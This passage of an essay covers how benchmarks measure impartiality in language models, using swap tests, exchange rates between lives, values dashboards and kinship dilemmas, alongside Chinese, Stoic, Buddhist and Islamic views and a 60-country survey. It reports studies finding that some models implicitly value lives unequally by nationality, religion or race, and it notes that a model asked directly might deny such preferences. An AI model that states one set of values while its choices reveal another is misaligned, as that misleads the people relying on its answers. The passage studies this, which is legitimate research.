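Amartya Sen also asked who takes part in the assessment. He called impartiality closed if the assessment stays within a fixed group, such as the members of one society, and open if it also gives adequate attention to the views of outsiders. He considered Rawls's veil closed, since the people behind it choose principles for their own society and may share its prejudices. For international relations, Rawls proposed another veil, with representatives of different societies behind it. A benchmark can be only partly open. If its items swap citizens of fifty countries for one another but all its authors come from one country, a model has to weigh foreigners'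 interests equally to score well, yet no one from outside that country has had a say in which attributes may count.

### The arithmetic of a swap test

Suppose two patients need the last bed in a ward, and the first is slightly more likely to recover. The first is Canadian and the second Kenyan. A model gives the bed to the first patient with probability 0.80. The researchers then exchange the nationalities, leaving every other word in place, and the probability falls to 0.60. The gap is 0.20, and the item scores 0.80:

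score = 1 − |p − p′|

where p and p′ are the probabilities of favouring the first party before and after the exchange. Their average, 0.70, reflects everything about the first patient except his nationality, including his better chances. Being the Canadian adds 0.10 to this and being the Kenyan subtracts 0.10.

The score doesn't show which nationality the model favoured, so researchers should also publish the direction of the gap. They should not replace the score with the average signed gap, because a model that favours Canadians by 0.20 in half the items and Kenyans by 0.20 in the other half would average zero, even though nationality affected every answer.

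A model can also score 1.00 without attending to the patients at all, by always picking the one named first. A model that always picks the patient less likely to recover scores 1.00 too. Researchers can detect the first habit by running each version of the item in both orders, but they need an answer key to detect the second, and an answer key brings in a standard other than impartiality.

Random variation in a model's answers lowers its score. Suppose a model's true probability is 0.80 in both versions and the researchers collect ten answers to each. The two observed shares will differ by about 0.14 on average, so a perfectly impartial model will score about 0.86. If its true probability were 0.99, it would score about 0.98. With few answers per item, models that nearly always give the same answer therefore look more impartial than models whose answers vary.

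Finally, swapping one word may change more than one fact. A model might give the Kenyan patient the bed because it assumes he has no other hospital to go to. A gap would then reflect a belief about hospitals rather than a difference in how the model values the two lives. Including the relevant facts about both patients in each item can reduce this problem.

### When kinship is on the list

In the official's case, the first party is the better-qualified stranger and the other is the official's competent nephew. Model A appointed the stranger in 90 of 100 answers and Model B in 60. If the researchers then swap the kinship, so that the nephew is the better-qualified candidate, and both models appoint him 98 times out of 100, Model A's gap is 0.08 and its score is 0.92, while Model B's gap is 0.38 and its score is 0.62. But if the researchers swap only the candidates' nationalities, both models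 could score 1.00, and so could a model that always appoints the nephew.

In the daughter's case, suppose a model approves of saving the single patient with probability 0.90 when he is her father. The researchers then swap the relationships, so that the single patient is a stranger and her father is one of the several others. The probability drops to 0.02, which gives a gap of 0.88 and a score of 0.12.

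They could have chosen a different exchange, since one of the strangers may also have a daughter with savings. If the two daughters trade places, each still chooses between her own father and other people, and the model approves of saving the father with probability 0.90 both times, so the item scores 1.00. The model applies the same rule to every family, that a child may put her own parent first. Brad Hooker, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes treating people impartially from applying a rule impartially. A court can apply without favouritism a rule that requires parents to look after their own children. Hooker also thinks that an impartial procedure for choosing rules would select some that leave people considerable room to favour their own.

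The scores of 0.12 and 1.00 are both correct. Which one enters the ranking depends on whether the researchers exchange kinship by itself, a moral decision they have to make before they can use the formula. They can decide differently for the two cases, since a person can consistently condemn the official and defend the daughter. A benchmark could therefore exchange kinship in the items about public posts but not in those about private savings. It would then rank models by that view of public and private duties, which Godwin would have rejected and which some defenders of family loyalty would reject for the opposite reason.

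### Exchange rates between lives

An exchange rate is how much of one outcome an agent will give up for one unit of another. In an example from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent who is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit has a rate of two.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated rates of this kind for human lives. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They generally asked each question ten times and always in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

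P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Equal means give 0.5, and the further apart the means, the more reliably the model picks the better outcome.

To get from utilities to exchange rates, they varied the number of people, N, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each country. Here b is the utility of one life and a shows how much the numbers matter. If two countries have the same a, then N lives in the first are worth M lives in the second when a ln(N) + b₁ = a ln(M) + b₂, which gives

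N / M = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

With a = 1 and values of b that differ by 2.3, the rate is about ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this rate between lives in the United States and lives in Japan for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In the same model's choices, about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. If asked directly, the model might answer that it doesn't prefer any country's people.

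This is close to a swap test. The outcomes differ in nationality and number, and a model that was impartial between nationalities would have a rate of 1 for every pair of countries. But the rate and the swap score can differ sharply, because the formula for the rate divides by *a*.

Suppose two countries' values of b differ by 0.5 and both spreads are 1. When the model chooses between one life from each country, it saves the person from the favoured country with probability 0.64. Swapping the nationalities changes this to 0.36, so the swap score is 0.72. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6. If a is 0.2, the rate is about 12, though the model's choice between two single lives is the same. A high exchange rate may therefore come from a mild preference between countries in a model whose choices depend little on how many people live. This would still be a serious fault, but mostly in how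 the model weighs the number of lives.

An ordinary average of rates can also be misleading. If one model has a rate of 10 and another has a rate of 1/10, their biases are opposite and equally strong, but the average is 5.05. Mazeika and colleagues combine rates using the geometric mean, which is 1 in this example. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* summarises its estimates of each rate by their median, because rates are skewed and have no upper limit.

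The forced choice is also open to objection. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when the format doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50, makes the fitted utilities predict other choices better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models were simply biased towards a letter, because the utilities depend only on the outcomes and can't capture that bias. Averaging is sensible on either interpretation, but the better fit doesn't show which is correct.

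They also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version held up when the language, phrasing, typography or option labels changed, and found high correlations. This is good evidence that the broad order of preferences is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are. A list of outcomes that runs from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact can keep nearly the same order while the small differences between countries change. It is also uncertain how far the utilities guide what a model does when it can answer freely. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

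The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to later models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which was not peer reviewed. For GPT-5, the exchange rates between non-white groups were close to 1, but white people counted for about a twentieth as much as the others. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across both race and sex. If these figures hold up, a test that swapped only non-white groups would have given GPT-5 a nearly perfect score, so the choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of attribute.

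### Favour, trust and compassion

Other tests resemble tests of impartiality but measure something else. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026) ranks prominent people, companies and countries by how strongly models favour them. It covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center presents every pair of names once in each order and has the model give a brief reason before it chooses. It then estimates a score for each name from these choices, using the formula behind chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means the model prefers the higher-scoring name at odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means it does so about 64% of the time.

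For countries, the two questions are whose growing influence the model would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. The dashboard's country ranking therefore measures favour and trust, not how much the citizens' interests count. A person may trust Norway more than Russia while believing that a Russian child's life matters as much as a Norwegian child's. One of the dashboard's questions about individuals, "Who do you care about more?", comes closer to measuring partiality.

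The Center for AI Safety leaves refusals out of the rankings. This makes the rankings harder to read as evidence of partiality, because declining to say which of two people one cares about more is arguably the impartial reply. If a model refuses 90 comparisons out of 100 and leans the same way in the other ten, its ranking is based only on those ten.

MORU ("moral reasoning under uncertainty") extends the group of concern beyond humans. It comes from CaML, which studies how to make models more compassionate towards animals and other non-human beings. It has 67 questions, each in English, Malay and Hindi, for a total of 201. In some, the model plays a researcher who has found organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. A colleague wants to drill faster, which would probably kill any organisms nearby. Other questions concern digital minds and vulnerable humans, or offer the model ten points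 of mathematical ability in exchange for two points of compassion.

MORU scores models on 16 dimensions. The overall averages of ten models ranged from 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4% for GPT-5.2. Two of the largest differences between those two models were in how actionable their answers were (76% against 99%) and how openly they set out trade-offs (68% against 94%). All ten models scored badly on caution towards unfamiliar entities.

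These questions set the interests of possible minds against speed, cost or capability, but none of them swaps one being for another. A high total therefore shows compassionate, careful reasoning and practical advice, but not that a model gives the organisms on Europa the same consideration as creatures on Earth that are equally likely to suffer. To find out, a researcher could write a matching item about drilling near shellfish, state the same evidence of suffering in both, and compare how often the model slows the drilling in each.

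### Favouring one's own

Exchange rates show whether a model favours particular nations, but not whether it expects people of every nation to favour their own. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) studied that pattern in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They gave a model an identity, such as "a person from Japan", and a short account of something that had happened to another person, whose identity they also varied. They then asked the model to predict how strongly the other person felt, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 6,050 real events that people had described in their own words, and identities drawn from 21 nationalities, five religions and four racial or ethnic groups.

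The gap score is the average prediction when both people belong to the same group minus the average when they don't, divided by the spread of the pair averages. With the default prompt, the nationality gap was 2.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.33 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. If the spread is small, even a score of 2.40 may correspond to a small difference on the original scale.

If a model favours its assigned nationality by the same amount whatever that nationality is, no nation comes out ahead overall. Changing both the model's assigned identity and the identity of the person in the story from Japanese to Mexican would then leave the predictions the same, but changing only the person's identity would reveal the favouritism. The score measures predicted emotion, not moral weight, so a model that predicts less sadness in a foreigner may still treat the foreigner as equally entitled to help.

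*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) deals with kinship directly. In each item, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member, and the crime has one of four levels of severity. Six models were asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. There are 1,296 prompts, 27 for each combination of crime, relationship and severity.

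All the models reported less often as the culprit became closer to the witness and more often as the crime became more serious. But the effect of closeness depended heavily on the question. When asked what is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 0.9, and closeness made very little difference. The models' decisions about what they themselves would do followed the same pattern. When they predicted what people do, the reporting rate averaged only about 0.5 and fell much more steeply with closeness. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini judged that it was right to report a best friend who breaks into a house, but predicted that people would not do it.

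The design changes the relationship but keeps the crime the same. For the questions about what is right and what the model would do, it measures impartiality towards culprits in reporting crimes, and counts kinship among the attributes that should not matter. The predictions of what people do measure beliefs about human behaviour, so a model is not partial just because it expects brothers to protect each other. It is hard to say how accurate those beliefs are, because the human annotators in a pilot study judged whether 80 of the cases should be reported, not whether people would report them.

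*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* does not treat a high reporting rate as correct. It warns that consistently discounting loyalty may be coherent but "culturally selective", because people in parts of East and South Asia often give more weight to a person's relationships and role in moral judgments.

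## Whether impartiality is only a liberal ideal

A benchmark that penalises favouring kin may be enforcing one culture's ideal. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasts Silicon Valley's belief in the sovereign individual with the Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist belief that people depend on one another. He says no single set of values suits every people, though he admits that the contrast simplifies both sides.

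Philosophers have made this charge more precisely against John Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel objected that hiding from people what they will want from life presupposes an individualistic ideal, that everyone does best by pursuing their own path unimpeded. He argued that this disadvantages people who want above all to live in a community with shared goals. Seyla Benhabib added that Western theorists from Hobbes to Rawls had treated the experience of white, propertied or professional men as everyone's.

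These are good objections to the veil, but a standard of equal regard doesn't have to use it. If impartiality were only a liberal ideal, we should find few, if any, people who defended it without liberal premises.

### Mozi's argument for impartial care

Mozi was active in China from the late fifth to the early fourth century BCE, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* describes him as the first major intellectual rival to Confucius and his followers. His best-known doctrine is *jian'ai*, which translators render as "universal love", "impartial concern" or "inclusive care". Three chapters of the *Mozi*, a book he probably didn't write himself, defend it, and W. P. Mei's translation of them appears in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 4*. The main argument runs as follows:

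1. A good person tries to benefit the world and to remove what harms it.
2. The worst harms are wars between states, feuds between clans, crimes between individuals, and cruelty or disloyalty within families and courts.
3. People cause these harms because they care about their own side and not about the other. A thief loves his own household and not the one he robs.
4. If people regarded the states, households and persons of others as they regard their own, nobody would invade, usurp or steal.
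5. So partiality is wrong, and impartial care should replace it.

None of these steps involves individual rights or freedom of choice. Mozi's standard is the benefit of the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* credits his school with the earliest form of consequentialism, the view that actions or rules are right because of their results. *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* questions the consequentialist reading but does not treat Mozi as a liberal.

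The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. The thief has no concern for his victims. Someone can care more about his own family and still care too much about other families to rob them, so a milder partiality would also prevent most of these harms.

Mozi also argues from what his opponents would choose. In his example, a man is going to war and may not come back. He can leave his family with a friend who looks after other people's parents as he does his own, or with one who thinks this impossible and lets his friends go hungry. Mozi says even someone who argues against impartial care would not be foolish enough to choose the second friend.

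Mozi's choice between a partial and an impartial guardian is unfair, because the partial man in the story neglects even his friends. An ordinary partial person treats friends better than strangers and might make the best guardian, since a strictly impartial one would give the absent man's children no more than any other hungry children. The choice also shows only that people want others to be impartial, which even a selfish man wants. Mozi's parallel argument about rulers is better. He says that during an epidemic, anyone would prefer a ruler who puts his people before himself. All the ruler's subjects depend on him, so they share a reason to want this that friends choosing a guardian may lack.

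Some critics asked how impartial care could be compatible with filial piety. Mozi answered that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, so he should treat their parents well first, because people return kindness. This argument justifies impartial conduct by appealing to the son's partiality toward his own parents. It also fails where nobody can return the kindness. The strangers the daughter could save with her money may never be able to do anything for her father.

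Mozi didn't want to abolish family roles. The third chapter ends with the promise that impartial care will make fathers affectionate and sons filial. *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a blog discussion of an article by the philosopher Loy Hui-chieh, endorses Loy's view that the doctrine did not require equal obligations, treatment or feeling toward everyone. If that is right, Mozi might allow the daughter to pay for her father's treatment. He is stricter about public office. He praises the ancient kings Wen and Wu for rewarding the virtuous and punishing the wicked without favouring their own relatives, and his praise for them counts against the official who appoints his nephew.

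### Mencius's defence of graded love

Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, defended graded love, which is strongest for one's parents and weaker for people further away. *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, a podcast episode about the dispute, quotes his complaint that Mozi's impartial care amounts to having no father. The complaint is unfair if Mozi wanted sons to be filial. Mencius makes better arguments in his exchange with Yi Zhi, a follower of Mozi, which James Legge translates in the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong I*.

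Yi held that we should love everyone equally, beginning with our parents. Mencius pointed out that Yi had given his own parents lavish funerals, although Mohists recommended simple ones. He asked whether Yi really thought that a man felt no more affection for his brother's child than for a neighbour's baby. He then told a story in which people once threw their dead parents into ditches. When they later passed by and saw foxes and flies feeding on the bodies, they broke into a sweat, though not to impress other people, and went home for baskets and spades. In his account, burial grew out of what people felt for their own parents.

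Mencius concluded that Heaven gives living things one root and that the Mohist Yi gives them two. Many readers take this to mean that morality grows from love of one's parents and that impartial care cuts morality off from that source. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* instead reads the two roots as a special attachment to one's own people and a concern for everybody, and takes Mencius's complaint to be that Mohists embraced both.

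On either reading, feeling more for a nephew than for a neighbour's baby doesn't settle whether one owes the nephew more. Yi could have admitted to unequal feelings and still insisted that he had equal duties to both children. Instead he says that Mencius has instructed him. His reply proves little because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mencius's disciples or their disciples probably compiled the text.

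Graded love still includes concern for strangers. Elsewhere Mencius says that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and he urges a king to extend the care he gives his own elders and children to those of other families. He and Mozi would both condemn a man who let strangers starve while his own family feasted. They disagree about whether someone who has learned to care about everyone should still put his own family first.

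### Stoic, Buddhist and Islamic sources

Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century CE, pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles containing family, more distant relatives, neighbours, fellow citizens and finally all humanity. He advised drawing the outer circles inwards, for example by calling cousins brothers. This reduces the differences in concern without removing them. Cicero, who drew heavily on the Stoics in *On Duties*, put country and parents first among those we owe most. But he also wrote that a man who judges a friend's case must lay aside the role of friend.

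Some Buddhist writers went further and called for impartiality even between oneself and others. In *The Path of Purification*, a fifth-century CE manual, Buddhaghosa describes a test of whether a monk's kindness has become impartial. The monk is sitting with someone he loves, someone he neither likes nor dislikes, and an enemy when bandits demand one of the four to kill. If he would hand over anyone, including himself, his kindness is not yet impartial. Śāntideva, writing around the eighth century, argued that we should prevent suffering because it is suffering, regardless of whose it is, since no lasting self owns it.

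Śāntideva's argument is very different from liberal individualism. Rawls objected that utilitarianism doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously, whereas Śāntideva argues for equal concern by denying that the distinction is deep. But Buddhists didn't expect householders to give up their special duties. The Buddha's advice to a young man named Sigala includes duties to parents, spouses, friends and servants.

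The Qur'an tells believers to bear witness justly even against themselves, their parents and their relatives. The jurist Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328) treated public office as a trust and held that a ruler who passes over a better candidate in favour of a relative betrays God, the Prophet and the believers. In its list of those on whom believers should spend their private wealth, however, the Qur'an puts parents and close relatives before orphans, the poor and travellers.

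### Impartial without being liberal, and liberal without being impartial

The Mohists were impartial but illiberal. Chris Fraser, a scholar of Mohism, explains that they expected people to adopt impartial care by "identifying upward", or conforming to the judgments of their superiors. Rulers were to encourage conformity with rewards and punishments. To show that a ruler could change his people within a generation, Mozi cites a lord whose courtiers starved themselves because he liked slender waists, and another whose soldiers ran into a burning boat when he beat the drum. Mozi objects to what these lords used their power for, but not to their having so much power over people's lives. He counts the sage-king Yu's war against the Miao as an act of universal love, because Yu fought for the good of the world and not for his own wealth.

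Modern consequentialists face a related problem. If convicting an innocent man would prevent a deadly riot, weighing everyone's interests equally may justify convicting him. Liberals object that this would violate his rights, even though his interests get the same weight as anyone else's.

Liberals can also be partial. Yael Tamir, in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), defends special obligations to fellow nationals. Samuel Scheffler, another liberal, argues that people can't value their relationships without seeing reasons to favour those close to them, and that a morality that rejected all partiality would conflict with human nature. Rawls held that inequalities must benefit the worst off, but he applied this principle within societies, not between them.

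Mencius rejected both ideals. Besides defending graded love, he described five relationships with different norms: affection between father and son, righteousness between ruler and minister, separate functions for husband and wife, order between old and young, and trust between friends. He also thought people who work with their minds should govern those who work with their strength.

A benchmark therefore can't use a liberalism score to measure impartiality, or an impartiality score to measure liberalism. A model that gave every nationality equal weight but recommended strict obedience to the state would be close to Mozi's position, while one that defended free speech but put compatriots first would be close to Tamir's.

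### The case for partiality

Bernard Williams imagined a man who sees his wife and another person drowning and can save only one of them. Williams thought the man has "one thought too many" if he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. His wife might reasonably have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. Williams also argued that some projects and attachments are so central to people's identities that they would have no reason to be moral, or even to go on living, without them. More generally, according to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he thought moral philosophers claimed an authority over ordinary ethical experience that their theories did not have.

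The drowning case is persuasive about the husband's motive but less so about whether he acted rightly, which is what a bystander would ask. Benchmarks usually use the bystander's question, and anyone answering it has to think about what husbands are allowed to do.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued against the idea of a neutral standpoint in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He held that what counts as a good reason depends on a tradition of argument, and that liberalism has become one such tradition. On this view, telling the daughter to forget her upbringing and judge as a detached spectator means asking her to reason as a liberal. But MacIntyre was not a relativist, because he thought the members of a tradition could meet problems they could not solve by its standards, and might then find a better explanation of the failure in a rival tradition. An official raised to put his clan first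 could come to see his own tradition this way if patronage ruined the state that protects his clan.

Care ethics began partly as an objection to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which ranked universal principles of justice highest. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that this scale undervalued people, often women, who reason from their responsibilities to particular others. Later reviews found only small differences between men's and women's scores. That weakens the claim about women, but the scale may still be unfair to people of either sex who reason from care.

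Nel Noddings, another founder of care ethics, based obligation on actual caring relationships. In her early work she denied that she was obliged to care for starving children far away if that meant neglecting people close to her. The trouble with this view is that the people in greatest need may have nobody nearby who can help.

Iris Marion Young went further and called impartiality a fiction, because everyone reasons from a particular point of view and nobody can fully understand what it is like to occupy a different social position. Research on unconscious bias supports her doubt that anyone is perfectly impartial. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who learn about such biases tend to become more concerned with impartiality. An employer who can't remove all her prejudices still has good reason to reduce them when hiring.

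Confucian role ethics, developed by Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, starts from the idea that a person has no identity apart from her roles, such as daughter, neighbour and student. If this is right, an item that replaces the daughter's father with a stranger removes part of the identity of the person making the decision. The theory is harder to apply when roles conflict. The official is also an uncle, and he needs some way to decide which role governs the appointment.

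### Impartial rules that permit partial conduct

Many defenders of impartiality accept much of this. Brian Barry distinguished first-order impartiality, in everyday choices, from second-order impartiality, in the choice of rules and institutions. A theory can require the second without the first. For instance, people choosing rules impartially would probably let everyone decide whom to spend time with, and most people would then spend it with their friends.

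In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker gives three reasons why equal concern for everyone shouldn't settle every everyday decision. Common moral opinion endorses partiality within limits. Personal relationships are among the most valuable things in life and couldn't survive without it. Stamping it out would also take great effort, since each new generation would be born with the same strong tendency towards it. He still wants an impartial justification for the rules themselves, and expects the best rules to allow limited partiality. He thinks it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life rather than give a stranger an extra decade, and he sees a large grey area between such cases and those in which one should clearly favour one's mother.

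This partly answers Williams. The husband can act out of love without thinking about rules, and the rules can explain why he did nothing wrong. John Cottingham worried that people who justify rules impartially would start to make everyday decisions that way too. Hooker replies that hardly anyone has too much concern for strangers.

Partialists object more deeply that the two-level theory makes partiality derivative. Under that theory, the daughter may favour her father because a rule allowing children to do so has good results for everyone, or because impartial people would choose it. But she is likely to think that she should help him because he is her father, whatever the rule's effects. Hooker makes an exception for genetic engineering in his remark about the burdens of stamping out partiality. Suppose engineering could easily produce people who cared equally about everyone and were just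 as happy. A theory that evaluates rules by total well-being would then provide much less reason to permit partiality. A partialist would say that something valuable had been lost, and that any daughter who still loved her father would still have a special reason to help him.

Hooker could reply that close relationships are themselves part of a good life, so a world without them would be worse even if people felt just as happy. This brings the two views closer, but the daughter's reason still depends on what relationships contribute to the general good.

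Partialists also need to explain why a relationship should justify special treatment if all people are equally valuable, a question Um raises in *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*. Some philosophers appeal to the agent's projects and others to the value of the relationship. Simon Keller appeals to the person being helped. When a daughter helps her father, for example, facts about him give her a reason to help, and their relationship only makes those facts count as reasons for her. Um argues that a view centred on each person's equal worth has difficulty explaining the right motives for partial behaviour.

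Most benchmark designers don't need to settle this dispute. A two-level theorist and a partialist may both approve of the daughter's choice and condemn the official's, and a test that records only verdicts would give them the same score. The dispute matters when judge models grade the reasons in a written answer. A rubric that rewards impersonal justification would give a lower score to a model that replied "because he is her father", although Williams would have thought this the better answer.

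### The nephew, the daughter and the stolen sheep

The traditions largely agree that a better-qualified stranger should be appointed over a nephew. Mozi's praise of Wen and Wu, Cicero's rule for judges and Ibn Taymiyya's account of office as a trust all support this. The Buddhist monastic code requires a monk who allocates lodgings to be free from favouritism. Cottingham defends partiality but condemns a pope who makes his nephew a cardinal, because the position is not the pope's property.

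Mencius is a less clear case. He defines benevolence in a ruler as finding someone who will benefit the kingdom, which favours the stranger. But he also defends the sage-king Shun for giving a fief to his brother Xiang, who had repeatedly tried to kill him. He explains that Shun could not be emperor and leave his brother a commoner, and that officials governed the fief while Xiang received its revenue. So Mencius accepts giving relatives honours and income but is wary of giving them power. If the nephew's post were ceremonial, he might side with the official.

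These writers agree much less about the daughter. Godwin would have her save the strangers, and Śāntideva's argument supports the same choice. Mencius, Williams and role ethicists would support saving her father. Cicero and most Muslim jurists probably would too, since they treat supporting needy parents as a duty. Mozi's answer depends on whether Loy is right about how much partiality Mozi allowed. Hooker's rules would let her favour her father over one stranger with an equal need, but favouring him over several may fall in Hooker's grey area. Even people who think she should save her father may change their minds if the money would save a thousand strangers instead of three, and few of these writers say how many strangers it would take.

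A third case divides traditions that agree about the nephew. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people, fathers cover up for sons and sons for fathers, and that uprightness is found in this. The Qur'an, by contrast, instructs believers to bear witness even against their parents. Hecato, a Stoic whom Cicero discusses, took a position in between. He held that a son should not report his father for robbing a temple, but should put his country first if his father tries to become a tyrant and won't be dissuaded. An answer key that always rewards reporting a relative, or always rewards shielding him, therefore favors one side of a disagreement more than two thousand years old.

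### Origin and justification

Mozi refutes the claim that impartiality is only a liberal ideal, but he doesn't show that impartiality is neutral. Where a standard came from is a separate question from whether there is good reason to accept it. People in Asia and Africa inoculated against smallpox before Europeans did, but we know inoculation worked because inoculated people were less likely to die of smallpox. Similarly, tracing an answer key to Godwin or Mozi neither refutes nor justifies it.

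Origins can still be evidence. If all of a benchmark's authors grew up with the same view and never met a serious opponent of it, their agreement is weak evidence that the view is right. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach the same verdict independently from different premises, though that depends on why they agree. Mozi's followers, Cicero and Ibn Taymiyya all wrote with rulers or future office-holders in mind, and rulers benefit from officials who put the ruler before their own clans. This makes the agreement less surprising, but it doesn't discredit the verdict on the nephew, since ordinary people also gain from honest officials.

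Historical sources are also easy to cherry-pick. A benchmark author who wants Chinese support for impartiality can quote Mozi and leave out Mencius, although Mohism faded as a movement in early imperial China and Confucianism became the state's official teaching. Neither text shows what people in China believe today, which surveys would have to measure.

Western philosophers, including Williams, MacIntyre and Noddings, have also defended partiality. An answer key that gives a mark only for saving the strangers would penalize followers of both Williams and Mencius. It would be biased against partialists wherever they live, and would disadvantage some populations more than others only if partialists are more common in them.

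Rawls's later work suggests a better test than where an ideal came from. He hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could each find their own reasons to accept the same principles of justice, which he called an overlapping consensus. He was writing about citizens of a democratic society, so applying the idea to whole traditions goes beyond what he claimed. Still, it separates the two main cases well. A Mohist can accept the rule against appointing the nephew because favouritism causes disorder, a Muslim because office is a trust, and a partialist like Cottingham because the post isn't the official's to give. No comparable overlap supports a rule that the daughter must save the strangers, or a rule that she must save her father, so a benchmark that scores either answer as correct should state which moral view its answer key assumes.

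## How far people in different countries accept impartiality

Surveys and experiments can show how many people today accept an impartial standard, but most measure something narrower, such as how people divide money or whom they would rescue.

### Dividing $1,000

For *Universalism* (2025), Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, mostly by telephone. The samples were nationally representative, and the countries contain 85% of the world's population. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in their currency, and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. Each respondent answered two of five questions that paired a stranger from their own country with a family member, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. A final question paired a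 random person from their country with a random person from anywhere in the world.

The universalism score is the percentage of the money that a participant gives to the more distant person. Suppose a woman divides $1,000 between two people in each case. She gives a stranger $300 when the other person is her sister and $400 when it is a friend, so her domestic score is 35. She gives a foreigner $400 when the other person is a compatriot, so her foreign score is 40. Her composite score is the average, 37.5, which is close to the sample's average of 37. Someone who always splits the money equally scores 50.

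Cappelen and colleagues connect these splits to the weight a person gives to other people's interests. If the value of money to each recipient rises with its logarithm, then

share for the near person = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ is the weight on the near person's interests and w₂ the weight on the distant person's. A 63–37 split therefore implies that the near person counts about 1.7 times as much. The score doesn't depend on how generous people are overall, and someone who cares very little about either recipient, but equally little, still scores 50.

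About 27% of respondents always split the money equally, 60% gave the near person more but not everything, and 6% always gave the near person everything. Most respondents therefore fail a strict test of equal weight, but usually by a moderate amount.

An answer key concerns what people ought to do, and these splits might show only what they would do. To check, Cappelen and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents what division would be morally right. The average share for the near person was only 0.6 percentage points lower than the 63.4% in the ordinary version, so on average, people who favour those close to them think it is right to do so.

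No money changed hands, which is a limitation. Earlier work in the United States found that answers to such questions correlate strongly with choices about real money, but nobody ran that check in the other countries for this survey. The survey itself provides some evidence that the answers reflect behavior. Within countries, people who score 50 are 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who score 0, and this difference is almost the same in richer and poorer countries.

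The task also resembles the daughter's case much more than the official's, because respondents are giving away their own earnings. But the strangers the daughter could save are dying, while the two people in the survey are equally well off.

### Differences between countries and within them

National averages range from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Norway scores highest among the rich Western countries but comes only 17th overall, behind Zambia, Brazil, Morocco and Peru, among others. Germany and France are in the bottom third. We would expect these countries to rank higher if impartiality were mainly a Western ideal. Richer countries score slightly lower on average (r = −0.24), but the correlation is weak enough that it may be due to chance.

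How countries rank on impartiality depends on whether the question compares groups within a country or compatriots with foreigners. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East tend to be more even-handed between groups in their own country, while Western Europeans are particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. Scores for impartiality within a country fall as national income rises (r = −0.43), but scores for impartiality between compatriots and foreigners are unrelated to income. Different populations would therefore lose marks on a benchmark that swaps people's nationalities than on one that swaps their kinship or religion.

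Country explains only 8.4% of the variation in people's scores. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, but much of it probably reflects real disagreement between people in the same country. People agree more about which relationships matter most. In 55 of the 60 countries, respondents favoured family members more than any other group, and in 42 they favoured friends second most.

In most countries, women and younger people split the money a little more evenly. Graduates and city dwellers, however, are more universalist than their compatriots in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones. When all countries are pooled, universalists are more likely to support redistribution, immigration and aid to the foreign poor. But these links are about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in other rich countries, and universalism explains very little about political views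 in poorer ones. This may be part of why people in the West see impartiality as a liberal ideal, since in their own countries it often does go with left-wing politics.

Some evidence also links universalism to democracy. Among countries with similar incomes, more democratic ones score higher (r = 0.42). Cappelen and colleagues also compared age groups that had spent different shares of their lives under democracy, and migrants to the same country from more and less democratic ones. Both comparisons suggested that experience of democracy makes people more universalist.

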